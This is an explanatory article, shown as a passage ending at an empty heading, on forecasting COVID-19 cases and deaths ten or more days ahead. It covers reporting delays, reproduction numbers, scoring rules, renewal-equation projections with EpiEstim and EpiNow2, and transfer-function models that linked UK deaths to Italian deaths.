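# Forecasting daily COVID-19 infections and deaths more than ten days ahead with data-driven dynamic models

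## What was forecast, and the quantities involved

From the first months of 2020, universities, public health agencies and independent statisticians forecast the daily numbers of COVID-19 cases and deaths that authorities would report, usually one to three weeks ahead. Many used little more than the published counts. They fitted a dynamic model, a set of equations that projects a series forward from its recent values, and ran it past the last day of data. The forecast horizon is the number of days from that last day to the target day. Forecasting more than ten days ahead is hard for these models because infections take so long to appear in the counts.

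### From infection to report

*COVID-19 Pandemic Planning Scenarios* (2020), a set of values that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention drew up for modellers and last revised in March 2021, gives an average of about six days from infection to first symptoms. Among people who tested positive, the median wait from first symptoms to the test was two days. In most US states, the result then took another day or two to reach a health department and enter a daily total, according to Nash, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) in *Forecasting COVID-19 cases in US states using reconstructed incidence data*. An infection therefore takes nine or ten days to become a reported case, if it is reported at all.

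Some patients are hospitalized, and some die. The US column below gives CDC's medians for adults, which vary by age group, except for the first row, which is a mean. The UK column gives means calculated from *Meta-analysis of the severe acute respiratory syndrome coronavirus 2 serial intervals* (Challen, Brooks-Pollock and colleagues, 2021), which combined symptom-onset data with the records of about 9,900 hospital patients.

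| Step | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Infection to symptoms | about 6 days | 4.2 days |
| Symptoms to test | 2 days | 2.2 days |
| Symptoms to hospital admission | 4 to 6 days | 3.4 days |
| Symptoms to death | 16 to 19 days | 11.8 days |

The columns are similar for tests but differ widely for deaths. Wood (2021), in *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, collected three studies of fatal cases with mean times from symptoms to death of 17.8, 20 and 20.2 days. Those studies had only 24, 41 and 34 patients, but they correct for the fact that early in an epidemic the patients who will die slowly have not died yet. Challen and colleagues noticed that many of their patients had the same date for first symptoms and admission, and suspected that staff had entered the admission date when the true date of first symptoms was unknown. That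 would make delays counted from symptoms look shorter than they were. A little over three weeks from infection to death is probably the safer average, but delays vary widely, and even in the UK estimates the middle 95% ran from 3.6 to 42.9 days.

Deaths take time to appear in the statistics. Early in the UK epidemic, about 80% were reported within four days, according to *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*. The CDC's median delay for adults was 23 to 28 days. Some authorities publish deaths by date of report, some by date of death, and a few publish both.

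Most cases counted ten days from now will therefore be in people who have not yet caught the virus, while many of the people whose deaths will be counted that day are already infected. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2023) pooled 147 studies in *Assessing changes in incubation period, serial interval, and generation time of SARS-CoV-2* and found that the average time from infection to symptoms fell from 6.5 days for the original virus to 4.6 for Delta and 3.5 for the first Omicron subvariant. A ten-day forecast of cases made in January 2022 therefore depended more on future infections than one made in April 2020.

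### Infections are not cases

Incidence is the number of new infections, reported cases or deaths per day. Reported cases are the positive tests that an authority records on a given day, and they miss most infections. The CDC estimated that there were 11 infections per reported case, with a range of 6 to 24 depending on the place. It based this estimate on antibody surveys at ten US sites between late March and mid-May 2020, so it is a poor guide to later waves with different testing.

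The ratio also changed during the epidemic. Wood objects that testing rates and criteria changed as fast as infections, so a rise in cases may partly reflect a rise in testing. This is tolerable up to a point when forecasting reported cases, because the target is the count itself, including its errors. A constant undetected fraction does little harm, but a sudden change in it, such as when a new test centre opens or a government changes who may have a test, will spoil the forecast even if the model describes the epidemic correctly.

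### The reproduction number and the growth rate

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people an infected person infects. R_t is its value on day t, assuming that day's conditions continue. Infections grow when R is above one and shrink when it is below one. As Freeguard (2024) points out in *The story of the R number*, R can't be measured directly and is always estimated with a model.

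The growth rate, r, is the proportional change in incidence per day, and an analyst can estimate it from the counts alone. The Royal Society's *Reproduction number (R) and growth rate (r) of the COVID-19 epidemic* (2020) recommends publishing both r and the reproduction number, R, because r is easier to estimate and R is more informative about control measures. Estimates of both lag behind current transmission, by some weeks if they are based on deaths.

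Converting between the two requires the generation interval, the time between a person's infection and the infections that person causes. Challen and colleagues estimated a mean of 4.9 days with a standard deviation of 2.0 days. Because infections go unobserved, many studies instead use the serial interval, the time between the first symptoms of one person and the first symptoms of the person they infect. The serial interval can be negative because people sometimes develop symptoms before the person who infected them.

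Suppose every infected person infects R others exactly T days later. Incidence then multiplies by R every T days. A steady growth rate r multiplies it by e^(rT) over the same time, so

R = e^(rT), and therefore r = ln(R) / T.

*Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics* includes the same formula for two other viruses and gives the doubling time as ln(2)/r. With T = 4.9 days, the formula gives the following.

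| R | Growth per day | Doubling or halving time | Incidence after 10 days, from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −4.6% | halves in 15 days | 63 |
| 1.0 | 0 | none | 100 |
| 1.2 | 3.7% | doubles in 19 days | 145 |
| 1.5 | 8.3% | doubles in 8 days | 229 |
| 2.5 | 18.7% | doubles in 4 days | 649 |

The last column shows why small errors in R matter to a forecaster. When a week's data are noisy, it is easy to mistake an R of 1.2 for 1.5, which makes the forecast for ten days later more than 50% too high.

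Generation intervals vary from person to person, and the exact link between R and the growth rate r depends on their distribution. If they follow a gamma distribution with shape a and rate b, *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* gives r = b(R^(1/a) − 1). With the UK mean and standard deviation, an R of 1.5 then means growth of 8.6% a day, compared with 8.3% from the simple formula, and an R of 2.5 means 20% instead of 19%. The simple formula is good enough near R = 1.

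Official figures do not always fit the formula. SPI-M-O's *Consensus Statement on COVID-19* (2020), from the modelling group that advised the UK government, put R between 0.7 and 0.9 on 15 July 2020 and daily growth between −5% and −1%. For that range of R, the formula gives daily growth of −7% to −2%. The mismatch probably comes from how the group worked. According to the Royal Society, some member teams estimated R, some estimated r and some estimated both, and the members then agreed on ranges.

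### The weekly cycle

Daily counts rise and fall in a weekly cycle. In *Identification and attribution of weekly periodic biases in global epidemiological time series*, Gallagher, Creswell and colleagues (2025) divided each day's count by the average of the seven days centred on it, for 200 countries, and found that most reported too few deaths at weekends. In Israel the dip falls on Friday and Saturday, the weekend there. UK deaths show a strong weekly swing by date of report but no detectable swing by date of death, so the swing in that series comes from reporting. In *Oscillations in U.S. COVID-19 Incidence and Mortality Data*, Bergman, Sella and colleagues (2020) also traced the US swings to day-to-day differences in testing and in the reporting of deaths.

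A seven-day average cancels the regular weekly highs and lows because it includes each day of the week once. However, an average of the last seven days reflects the situation three days ago, so when cases grow by 3.7% a day it is about a tenth below the current level. A ten-day forecast that starts from such an average is in effect a thirteen-day forecast, unless the model allows for the lag. The alternative is to keep the daily counts and estimate an effect for each day of the week.

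### Forecasts and scenarios

A forecast is a claim about what will be reported, while a scenario describes the path cases will follow under a given condition, such as measures staying as they are or schools closing. The CDC warned that its planning scenarios were not predictions and left out any change in behaviour.

In practice, forecasts and scenarios overlap. Nash and colleagues build a scenario by holding R constant for 28 days, then treat it as a forecast by scoring it against what happened. In 2020 the Economics Observatory, a British site where economists answer policy questions, expected forecasts based on past data to fail when new measures took effect, and suggested that the gap between forecast and outcome might show how well the measures worked. That is a reasonable way to evaluate a lockdown, but if modellers count their accurate projections as forecasts and call the inaccurate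 ones scenarios, nobody can score their forecasts.

### How to score a forecast

The simplest measure is the absolute error, the distance between the forecast and the outcome. It doesn't measure how sure the forecaster was, so most groups also published prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fell inside these intervals, and it should be about 80% for 80% intervals. Intervals too wide to be useful can still have high coverage, so a good score must also reward narrow intervals.

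*Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) set out the measures that became usual for COVID-19 forecasts. The interval score is the width of the interval plus a penalty that grows with the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. For an 80% interval, the penalty is ten times that distance. The weighted interval score (WIS) averages the absolute error of the median with the scores of several intervals. For both scores, lower values are better.

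Suppose two forecasters both give a median forecast of 100 deaths for a certain day. Anna's 80% interval is 80 to 130 and Ben's is 60 to 160. If 150 people die, both have an absolute error of 50. Anna's interval score is 250, which is 50 for the interval's width plus 10 × 20 for the miss. Ben's is 100, the width of his interval, because the outcome falls inside it. The weighted interval score (WIS) for a median and a single 80% interval is half the absolute error plus a tenth of the interval score, divided by 1.5. That gives Anna 33.3 and Ben 23.3, and lower is better. If 110 people had died, Anna would have scored 6.7 and Ben 10, because both intervals would have contained the outcome and hers is narrower.

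The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures how far the whole forecast distribution lies from the outcome. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS equals the absolute error. With many intervals, the WIS approximates the CRPS. Both are proper scores, meaning that forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe.

The choice of score can change which forecast ranks higher. Bracher and colleagues compare a forecast centred on 60 with a slightly narrower one centred on 80, when the outcome is 190. The logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome, ranks the first higher because its longer tail gives 190 a slightly higher probability. The WIS ranks the second higher because it is closer, with 88.9 against 105.3 (lower is better), according to a later *Correction* by Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2022). Closeness seems the better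 criterion for someone counting hospital beds. In *When are predictions useful?*, Marshall, Parker and Gardner (2024) propose including in the score a threshold that depends on the decision the forecast will inform.

Scores computed on raw counts also grow with the size of the epidemic, so large states and large waves dominate any average. Nash and colleagues take logarithms of the counts before scoring, so the scores measure proportional errors.

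These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline forecast, a simple rule that a useful model should beat. A WIS of 30, for example, may be excellent or terrible depending on how hard the week was to predict. In *Short-term forecasts to inform the response to the Covid-19 epidemic*, Funk, Abbott and colleagues used a baseline that keeps every quantity at its current value, with a spread taken from past day-to-day changes. This baseline is easy to beat when cases are doubling every four days but hard to beat on a plateau. It also matters whether a forecast was made in real time, before the outcome and from the data then available, or retrospectively, often from data that the authorities had since revised.

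### Who needed the forecasts

In late March 2020, six groups in the UK began pooling their forecasts for SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group for emergencies. Funk and colleagues report that the groups forecast deaths, hospital admissions and occupied beds, including intensive care beds, for each day up to three weeks ahead. Hospitals were freeing up capacity at the time and had to know how much they would need. Ten days is a natural horizon for that decision because many patients who need intensive care are still in hospital ten days after admission. CDC figures put the median hospital stay for American adults who needed intensive care at 10 to 14 days, including time on ordinary wards. In the United States, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts from many teams and supplied the federal government's public forecast page.

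Governments also wanted warning of a peak or a second wave so they could time the start and end of restrictions. According to Freeguard, at the height of the pandemic the UK groups ran their models for R on Monday and the government published the agreed range on Friday, so several days of any forecast horizon had passed before the public saw the range.

Some modellers forecast more than ten days ahead by estimating the current reproduction number, R, and projecting it forward with the renewal equation, in which new infections equal R times a weighted sum of past infections. Others use system identification, in which they choose the structure of a dynamic model and estimate its parameters from the time series, with little or no epidemic theory. A third group keeps an epidemic model, such as the SIR model that divides a population into susceptible, infectious and removed people, and lets its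 parameters change over time as conditions change. Sceptics think no method is very reliable beyond a week or two.

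## Projecting the reproduction number forward

Modellers can forecast cases by estimating the current reproduction number, R, and using it to calculate how many people today's infected will infect, how many those people will infect in turn, and so on to the end of the forecast horizon. The method is older than the pandemic. Nouvellet, Cori and colleagues (2018), in *A simple approach to measure transmissibility and forecast incidence*, used it in a forecasting challenge and did well, though their accuracy fell when incidence departed from an exponential curve. By the end of 2020, anyone with daily case counts could use the method through two free software packages, EpiEstim and EpiNow2.

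### The renewal equation

Both packages use the renewal equation:

E[I_t] = R_t × Σ w_s I_(t−s), where the sum runs over s = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

I_t is the number of new infections on day t, E[I_t] is its expected value, and I_(t−s) is the number of new infections s days earlier. The weight w_s is the share of a person's onward infections that happen s days after their own, so the weights add up to one and form the distribution of the generation interval. The sum, which epidemiologists write as Λ_t, measures the population's total infectiousness on day t. Multiplying it by R_t gives the expected number of new infections.

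Suppose carriers of an imaginary disease cause 20% of their infections after one day, 50% after two days and 30% after three. If 100, 120 and then 150 people caught it on the last three days, Λ for today is 0.2 × 150 + 0.5 × 120 + 0.3 × 100 = 120. With an R of 1.5, a forecaster should expect 1.5 × 120 = 180 infections today. Conversely, someone who counted 180 infections today would estimate R as 180 / 120 = 1.5.

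*A New Framework and Software to Estimate Time-Varying Reproduction Numbers During Epidemics* (Cori, Ferguson and colleagues, 2013), which introduced EpiEstim, compares R_t to life expectancy. A statistician can calculate life expectancy now by assuming that death rates stay as they are. The matching assumption for R_t is that today's conditions last, and a forecaster who projects R_t forward is predicting that they will.

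### Estimating R with EpiEstim

Cori and colleagues treat each day's count as a Poisson variable with mean R_t × Λ_t. A Poisson count varies by roughly the square root of its mean, so a day with 100 expected cases will usually have between 80 and 120. This makes estimates of R from single days erratic, so the method assumes that R was constant over the last τ days, often a week.

The estimate is Bayesian. The analyst starts with a gamma distribution for R, with shape a and scale b, and updates it with the counts in the window. A gamma prior and Poisson counts give a posterior that is also a gamma distribution, so a spreadsheet can do the calculation:

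shape = a + Σ I_s, and scale = 1 / (1/b + Σ Λ_s),

where both sums run over the days of the window. The posterior mean is the shape times the scale. The standard deviation, as a fraction of the mean, is one over the square root of the shape.

In the web appendix to the paper, a is 1 and b is 5, which gives a prior mean of 5. That is very high for COVID-19 under restrictions, but the prior has little effect because it carries only the weight of one extra case. Suppose the window contains 840 cases and the daily values of Λ add up to 700. The posterior then has shape 841 and mean 841 / 700.2, or 1.20. Its relative standard deviation is 1/29, or 3.4%, so the 95% interval for R runs from about 1.12 to 1.28.

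The precision of the R estimate depends only on the number of cases in the window. With this prior, 11 cases bring the relative standard deviation down to 30%, and 99 bring it to 10%. At 1,000 cases a day, a one-week window gives an interval of 1.17 to 1.23 around an R of 1.2. This interval is too narrow to believe, because real counts vary far more than Poisson counts do.

With a short window τ, chance and reporting quirks move the estimate, while a long window smooths them out but includes days when R may have been different. Cori and colleagues tried windows of one day and one, two and four weeks on the 1918 influenza epidemic in Baltimore. The one-day estimates varied so much that they could see no trend. The four-week estimates were smooth, but they put R's fall below one later than the weekly estimates did. They chose a week, which for COVID-19 also evens out the weekly reporting cycle.

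Estimates of R are also little affected when a constant share of infections goes undetected. In simulations where authorities reported as little as 20% of infections, the estimates were about right on average but less precise. Even so, *Real-time estimation of the epidemic reproduction number* (Nash, Nouvellet and Cori, 2022) lists poor incidence data among the main problems in using the package.

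COVID-19 also poorly suits the original method, which applies the renewal equation to dates of first symptoms and takes the weights from the serial interval. This is exact only if people never become infectious before their symptoms start, but people with COVID-19 often infect others before they have any.

### From an estimate to a forecast

Once the analyst has a posterior distribution for R, the projection goes like this:

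1. Draw a value of R from the posterior.
2. Calculate Λ for tomorrow from the counts so far, and multiply it by R.
3. Draw tomorrow's count from a Poisson distribution with that mean.
4. Add the simulated count to the series as if it were real, and repeat steps 2 and 3 for the next day, until the end of the horizon.
5. Go back to step 1 and draw another R, a few thousand times in all.

The central forecast for each day is the median of the simulated counts, and the 80% prediction interval is the range that holds the middle 80% of them. Most of Λ comes from simulated infections after one generation interval, and nearly all of it does beyond ten days, so any error in R compounds.

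In step 1, it matters whether R is drawn once per run or once per day. The help page *Project future incidence* describes a function for these simulations in the software package projections, which by default draws a new R for every simulated day. High and low draws then partly cancel within each run, which narrows the intervals. But if R is really 1.3 and the analyst believes it is 1.2, the error is the same every day and does not cancel. When the level of R is uncertain, it is better to keep one value for the whole run, which the function also allows.

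### What an error in R does to the forecast

Suppose an authority reports 1,000 cases a day and the generation interval is exactly five days. Ignoring chance, daily cases after t days are 1,000 × R^(t/5).

| R | Day 7 | Day 14 | Day 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1,140 | 1,310 | 1,490 |
| 1.2 | 1,290 | 1,670 | 2,150 |
| 1.3 | 1,440 | 2,080 | 3,010 |

If a forecaster estimates R at 1.2 when it is 1.3, the estimate is 8% too low. The resulting forecast is too low by about 11% after one week, 20% after two and 29% after three. At 1,000 cases a day, Poisson noise adds only about 3%, so by the second week the width of a well-calibrated prediction interval comes almost entirely from uncertainty about R.

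An error in the generation interval affects the forecast much less. Suppose cases have been growing steadily by 3.7% a day. An analyst who uses a five-day interval will estimate an R of 1.2, and one who uses 3.6 days will estimate 1.14. If each projects forward with the same interval they used to estimate R, both forecasts grow by 3.7% a day and reach 1,670 cases on day 14. This is fortunate, because published forecasts have used mean intervals from 3.6 to 6.5 days. The errors cancel exactly only while growth is steady, so the two forecasts will differ somewhat if the growth rate has recently changed.

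Projecting a constant R is close to extending the recent growth rate. This makes it less surprising that, in *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19*, Banholzer, Mellan and colleagues (2023) found statistical time-series models at least as accurate as EpiEstim and EpiNow2.

### What EpiNow2 adds

EpiEstim takes the reported series, perhaps shifted back by a fixed number of days, as the series of infections. Abbott, Hellewell and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the time-varying reproduction number of SARS-CoV-2*, describe EpiNow2, which treats infections as unknown quantities and estimates them together with R. The model has three layers:

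- Infections follow the renewal equation, I_t = R_t × Σ w_s I_(t−s).
- Expected reports are delayed infections, D_t = Σ ξ_s I_(t−s), where ξ_s is the probability that the delay from infection to report is s days.
- Actual reports scatter around D_t multiplied by an effect for the day of the week. They follow a negative binomial distribution, which is like a Poisson distribution with an extra parameter for additional spread.

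EpiNow2 searches for histories of infections and R that could plausibly have produced the reported counts, and returns thousands of them. Someone infected ten days ago may not be in the counts yet, so little data constrains the recent part of each history, and the histories differ more towards the present. EpiEstim's narrow intervals don't account for this uncertainty. EpiNow2 can also scale up the latest days' counts to allow for reports still to come, though in 2020 Abbott and colleagues dropped the last three days of data instead.

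R must be constrained, because if it could take any value each day, the model could fit any series perfectly. By default, EpiNow2 uses a Gaussian process, a prior that favors smooth curves in which nearby days have similar values. Abbott and colleagues set this prior so that the time over which R changes appreciably was almost certainly between 2 and 21 days. The alternative is a random walk, in which R takes a random step up or down every day or every week. Either way, the model uses the data to estimate how fast R changed, and the analyst does not have to choose a window.

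The important setting for a forecast is how R behaves after the last day of data. *Model definition*, a page of the package's documentation, describes several options. By default, the Gaussian process continues, and R drifts from its last value with growing uncertainty. Users can instead have R return to its long-run average, hold it fixed, or lower it as the number of people still susceptible falls. The resulting forecasts are similar for the first few days but can be very different after two weeks.

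Abbott and colleagues' website published daily estimates of R for countries and regions around the world, with 14-day forecasts that held R at its last estimated value. They warned that the forecasts were "indicative only" and deserved less weight than the estimates of current R, because the forecasts left out future changes in contacts and control measures. Their software package has since added the ability to forecast deaths or hospital admissions from cases. *Evaluation and estimation of epidemic trajectories for SARS-CoV-2*, a 2026 study of Gauteng Province in South Africa, used the package.

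### Forecasts for 81 countries

Bhatia, Parag and colleagues report the largest test of the approach in *Retrospective evaluation of real-time estimates of global COVID-19 transmission trends*. Every week for 39 weeks, from 8 March to 29 November 2020, they estimated R for each country with sustained transmission and forecast its daily deaths. They evaluated the results for 81 countries.

They used deaths instead of infections in the renewal equation because they thought countries recorded deaths more consistently than cases. If a constant share of infected people die, deaths grow at the same rate as infections did earlier, so the equation gives the same R. However, their R describes transmission about 19 days before the most recent data.

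*Supplementary Information for Global predictions of short- to medium-term COVID-19 transmission trends* (2021) gives the equations for one-week-ahead forecasts that combine three models with equal weight.

**RtI0** estimates R from only the last ten days of deaths. The renewal equation also depends on deaths before that window, which the model treats as unknown and estimates jointly with R. It therefore makes no assumption about earlier transmission.

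**APEestim** uses the whole series and chooses the window length by testing. For each candidate length, it goes through the past day by day, forecasts the next day's deaths, and records the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual number. It then selects the length with the lowest total. The choice of τ therefore depends on past forecast performance instead of the analyst's judgement, but only for forecasts one day ahead.

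**DeCa** forecasts deaths from cases. It weights past cases by the probability of each delay from report to death, which gives the number of people who would die on a given day if every case were fatal. Dividing actual deaths by that number gives a running fatality ratio, and the model applies the latest ratio to the cases already reported. The assumed delay averages ten days with a standard deviation of two, so deaths in the coming week depend almost entirely on known cases. For later days, the model also needs future cases, which it sets to the last week's average. From about day ten, the forecast therefore depends mainly on the assumption that cases stay flat.

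Bhatia and colleagues also tried giving more weight to whichever model had done best recently, and found no substantial improvement.

#### The four-week rule

Forecasts up to four weeks ahead used the renewal equation with a modified R. The method started from the latest weekly estimate of R and went back one week at a time for as long as the earlier week's 95% interval overlapped the latest one. It then sampled R from all those weeks, with probabilities that fell exponentially with age. The rate of decline was retuned each week to minimize the error of the previous week's forecasts. If a country's R had been stable for two months, the forecast drew on estimates from the whole period, but after a sharp change it used only those from the weeks since.

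They then lowered R as immunity grew. They divided it by the share of the population still susceptible to get the value R would have if nobody were immune, then multiplied that value by the share susceptible on each day of the forecast. To find these shares, they estimated infections from deaths, using a fatality ratio adjusted for each country's age structure.

In a country of 10 million people where 1 million have had the virus and R is 1.2, 90% of the population is still susceptible, and R would be 1.33 without immunity. If another 200,000 people catch the virus during the forecast, the susceptible share falls to 88% and R to 1.17. The correction is small over four weeks unless the epidemic is very large, and Bhatia and colleagues agree that immunity had little effect on the trends of early 2020. But the correction stops a forecast from growing exponentially past the size of the population.

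#### The results

| | One week ahead | Four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes inside the 50% interval | 56.3% | 45.6% |
| Mean relative error | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Weeks with a relative error below 1 | 91.1% | 66.0% |

All these figures are for the four-week method. Average coverage across countries and weeks stayed close to 50% even in the fourth week, when it was 45.6%, but the standard deviation at four weeks was 40.9 percentage points. Such a large spread means that in many weeks nearly all the days fell inside the interval or nearly all fell outside, so a planner in a given country could not count on half the days falling inside it.

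The relative error measures the distance between the simulated paths and the actual deaths, as a multiple of those deaths, so it also increases when the paths spread too widely. It rose more than sixfold while coverage changed little, probably because the intervals became very wide. A few extreme forecasts inflate the average of 2.6, as its standard deviation of 28.3 shows. Some forecasts from early 2020 were for enormous numbers of daily deaths. The last row, which is less sensitive to such forecasts, shows that the four-week forecast was off by at least as much as the deaths themselves in a third of cases. Bhatia and colleagues considered the error beyond four weeks unacceptable.

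For one-week forecasts, the three-model combination had a smaller error than a baseline, the average of the last ten days, in 74.4% of weeks when deaths were definitely growing and 76.8% of weeks when they were definitely falling. The baseline did better in 69.3% of weeks classed as "likely growing" and 75.3% of those classed as "indeterminate". So the combination is useful when there is a clear trend to extend, but otherwise it adds noise to the forecast.

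The paper presents the four-week method's predictions of the epidemic's phase, such as "definitely growing" or "likely stable", as more reassuring than they were. The phase predicted four weeks ahead matched the later estimate in only 28.9% of weeks. When the predicted phase was wrong, it seldom pointed in the opposite direction (14.8% of the time), but many of the wrong predictions were vague.

They also made the test easier by leaving out 53 countries whose reported deaths fluctuated too much and by smoothing the observed deaths with a three-day average before scoring. Both choices are defensible, but a forecaster with a noisier series should expect worse results.

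### Holding R at its last value

R changes when governments close schools, people grow fearful or tire of precautions, and new variants arrive. A method that holds R near its last value will miss turning points, which is when a forecast would be most useful.

Mishra, Scott and colleagues (2022), in *A COVID‐19 model for local authorities of the United Kingdom*, ran a renewal model for 391 areas of the UK from September 2020, mostly daily, and published three-week projections. R followed a random walk, equally likely to rise or fall each week. In most months the projections were about right on average. Those from December 2020 were generally too low, most likely because the more transmissible Alpha variant was spreading, and those from January 2021 were too high because of the national lockdown. Mishra and colleagues call this "expected behaviour", since the model projects the current state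 of the epidemic and is not meant to predict policies or variants.

Bhatia and colleagues also concede that constant transmission is plausible for a week but unlikely to hold for longer, and that their errors were large near turning points. Their four-week rule partly addresses this by using a longer record of R and allowing for immunity, but it does not account for future behaviour or policy.

The stronger argument for the simple models is that the alternatives did worse. In 2020 several groups tied R to mobile phone mobility data or to lists of government measures, which should give some warning of a change in R. According to Bhatia and colleagues, the link between mobility and transmission then weakened in most countries, and models that relied on such data could no longer fit the course of the epidemic. Many of the other multi-country efforts shut down, while their own simple models kept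 running for more than 100 weeks. Mishra and colleagues add that reliable data on new measures seldom arrive in time, and that a measure's effect on R can be measured only after it occurs.

Without a way to predict the next change in R, its last value is a sensible central forecast. Narrow intervals are still unjustified, because forecasters know that R changes even when they cannot predict how. Many nevertheless hold R completely fixed. *Real-time estimation and forecasting of COVID-19 cases and hospitalizations* does this for Wisconsin, though it forecasts only seven days ahead.

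EpiNow2 makes it easy to let R vary in the simulations, which then show a wide range of outcomes. The earlier example had 1,000 cases a day, a five-day generation interval and an R of 1.2. If R typically changes by about 10% from one week to the next, the 95% interval for day 14 runs from about 900 to about 3,100 cases, even if the forecaster knows the current R exactly.

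## Identifying a model from the time series alone

Engineers use system identification to predict systems they understand only roughly, such as a river that rises some hours after heavy rain. They record the input and the output, fit a range of candidate equations to the two records, and keep the simplest one that reproduces the output well. The form of the equation therefore comes from the data, whereas the renewal equation fixes it in advance and leaves only R to estimate. System identification also needs no generation interval.

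Identifying a model from the time series alone was attractive in 2020, when much about the virus was unknown. The Cambridge Faculty of Economics, summarizing an early paper by Andrew Harvey and Paul Kattuman, reports their complaint that models built on epidemic theory are "forced to rely on many assumptions and unknowns". A purely statistical model also rests on assumptions, but the analyst can check most of them. For instance, if the model's errors follow a pattern, something is missing from the equation.

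It is hard to identify an epidemic model from the time series alone because there are few repetitions to learn from. A hydrologist can study a river through a hundred storms, but by June 2020 the UK had had only one wave of COVID-19. Many equations produce a curve that rises and falls once, so a model can fit that wave very closely and still have the wrong structure for the next one.

### Trend, weekly cycle and noise

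Young and Chen (2021), in *Monitoring and forecasting the COVID-19 epidemic in the UK*, applied these methods from control engineering to daily deaths in the UK and Italy. They prefer to fit an equation first and accept a theory only if it agrees with that equation. They object to the usual practice of starting from a theory, such as the SIR model, and then fitting it. Young had once followed his preferred order for a population of Australian blowflies, and his equation turned out to be consistent with a model that ecologists had already proposed, but he and Chen completed only the fitting for COVID-19.

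They began with dynamic harmonic regression, which splits each day's count into three parts:

y(k) = T(k) + W(k) + e(k).

Here y(k) is the count on day k, T is the trend, W is the weekly cycle and e is noise. The cycle is a sum of waves with periods of 7 and 3.5 days. The height and timing of these waves would be constant in an ordinary regression, but they drift in the dynamic version, so the model can follow a weekly cycle that grows stronger or changes shape, as the UK's did. The trend also drifts, and a noise-variance ratio, which the software estimates from the data, controls how freely each part can change. A part stays fixed when its ratio is zero and follows even short-lived fluctuations in the data when the ratio is high.

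The software first runs forward through the data, updating its estimates with each new day, then runs backward, using the later data to revise the estimates for earlier days. The resulting trend extends to the latest day, whereas a centred seven-day average stops three days before the end of the series. The trend's last few values change as more data arrive.

Young and Chen derive two measures from the trend. The rate of change is how much daily deaths rise or fall in a day. Dividing it by the trend gives the specific growth rate, which is the growth rate r allowed to vary from day to day. If the trend stands at 10 deaths per million and is falling by 0.4 a day, the rate of change is −0.4 and the growth rate is −4% a day. With a generation interval of 4.9 days, that would mean an R of about 0.82. They offer both measures as quick supplements to R, which they consider slow and difficult to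 compute.

The rate of change in deaths reaches its maximum before deaths do, so once it starts to fall, a peak is probably near. In the UK it crossed zero on 11 April 2020, when the first wave of deaths peaked. The rate is also sensitive to short-lived changes in the data. On 1 June it became clearly positive, which looked like the start of a second epidemic, but by 4 June it was heading back below zero. From 31 August it rose and stayed up, and a second wave of deaths followed.

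For confirmed cases, the rate of change turned positive two days before the sharp summer rise. Young and Chen computed this rate with data up to 27 September, so the backward pass already included data from the rise. Anyone tracking the rate during the summer would probably have had less warning.

### What a transfer function does

A forecaster can extend the latest trend, but over two weeks small errors in its slope add up. It would be better to have another series that makes the same movements earlier. A transfer function is a linear dynamic model that turns one time series into another, possibly after a fixed delay. In its simplest form it is

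T × dx/dt = G × u(t − d) − x(t),

where u is the input, x is the output and d is the delay in days. The gain G sets how large the output eventually becomes for a given input, and the time constant T (no relation to the trend above) sets how quickly it gets there.

Deaths in one country might follow those in another with a gain of 1.2, a delay of 15 days and a time constant of 5 days. If the leading country has long had 100 deaths a day, the following country has 120. When deaths in the leading country jump to 200 a day and stay there, deaths in the following country remain at 120 for 15 days. They then climb towards 240, reaching 196 after five more days and 224 after ten.

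A delay of 15 days is valuable for forecasting because the forecast for each of the next 15 days depends on input that is already known. Errors therefore do not compound as they do when R is projected forward.

### UK deaths from Italian deaths

In spring 2020, the UK's epidemic looked like Italy's 15 days later. The UK's population is about 1.12 times as large as Italy's, and its cumulative deaths settled at roughly 1.2 times the Italian total of 15 days before. The ratio later crept up to 1.25, because the UK had a burst of extra deaths between 25 and 31 March. A forecaster could have multiplied today's Italian deaths by 1.25 and called the result the UK's deaths in 15 days. Young and Chen identified a transfer function, which can also alter the shape of the curve, in four steps:

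1. They fitted a smooth curve to Italian deaths by treating the whole wave as the response to a single kick, the arrival of the virus in Italy.
2. They used this curve as the input and identified a transfer function from it to UK deaths.
3. They subtracted the result from the actual UK deaths and applied dynamic harmonic regression to what was left, which gave them the UK's weekly cycle.
4. They removed that cycle from the UK series and repeated step 2 with the cleaner data.

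The first step uses a smooth curve instead of the actual Italian counts because those counts contain Italy's own weekly cycle and reporting noise. Errors in an input bias the estimated relationship, usually by making it look weaker than it is, and the smooth curve avoids this.

The final model accounts for 98.5% of the variance in UK daily deaths. With deaths measured per million people, its errors have a variance of 0.25, so it is typically off by about 0.5 deaths per million, or 34 deaths a day across the UK. The only period it could not reproduce was the burst in late March.

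The model fits closely, but explaining 98.5% of the variance is less impressive than it sounds. UK deaths rose from almost none to more than 900 a day and then fell most of the way back, so any curve that rises and falls at the right time will explain most of the variance. The model's weekly cycle also came from the same data.

The forecasts are a better test. Young and Chen show 15-day forecasts from 1, 7 and 14 May 2020 and score the first seven days of each with the same measure, the share of variance explained. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than a flat line at the average. The forecasts from 1 and 14 May scored above 0.8. The 7 May forecast scored lower. Leaving out its first day raises its score to 0.61, with a typical error of 1.27 deaths per million, or about 86 deaths a day.

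Daily deaths fell only a little in any one of those weeks, so much of the variance within a week came from the weekly cycle. The scores probably reflect how well the model continued that cycle as much as how well Italian data predicted UK deaths. Young and Chen note that the forecasts deteriorate a little after seven days, and they consider a seven-day forecast the most useful in practice. The method forecasts up to 15 days ahead, but their scores support it only for the first seven. They give no baseline forecast, so the paper doesn't show how much the method improves on, say, multiplying by 1.25.

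### Losing the Italian lead

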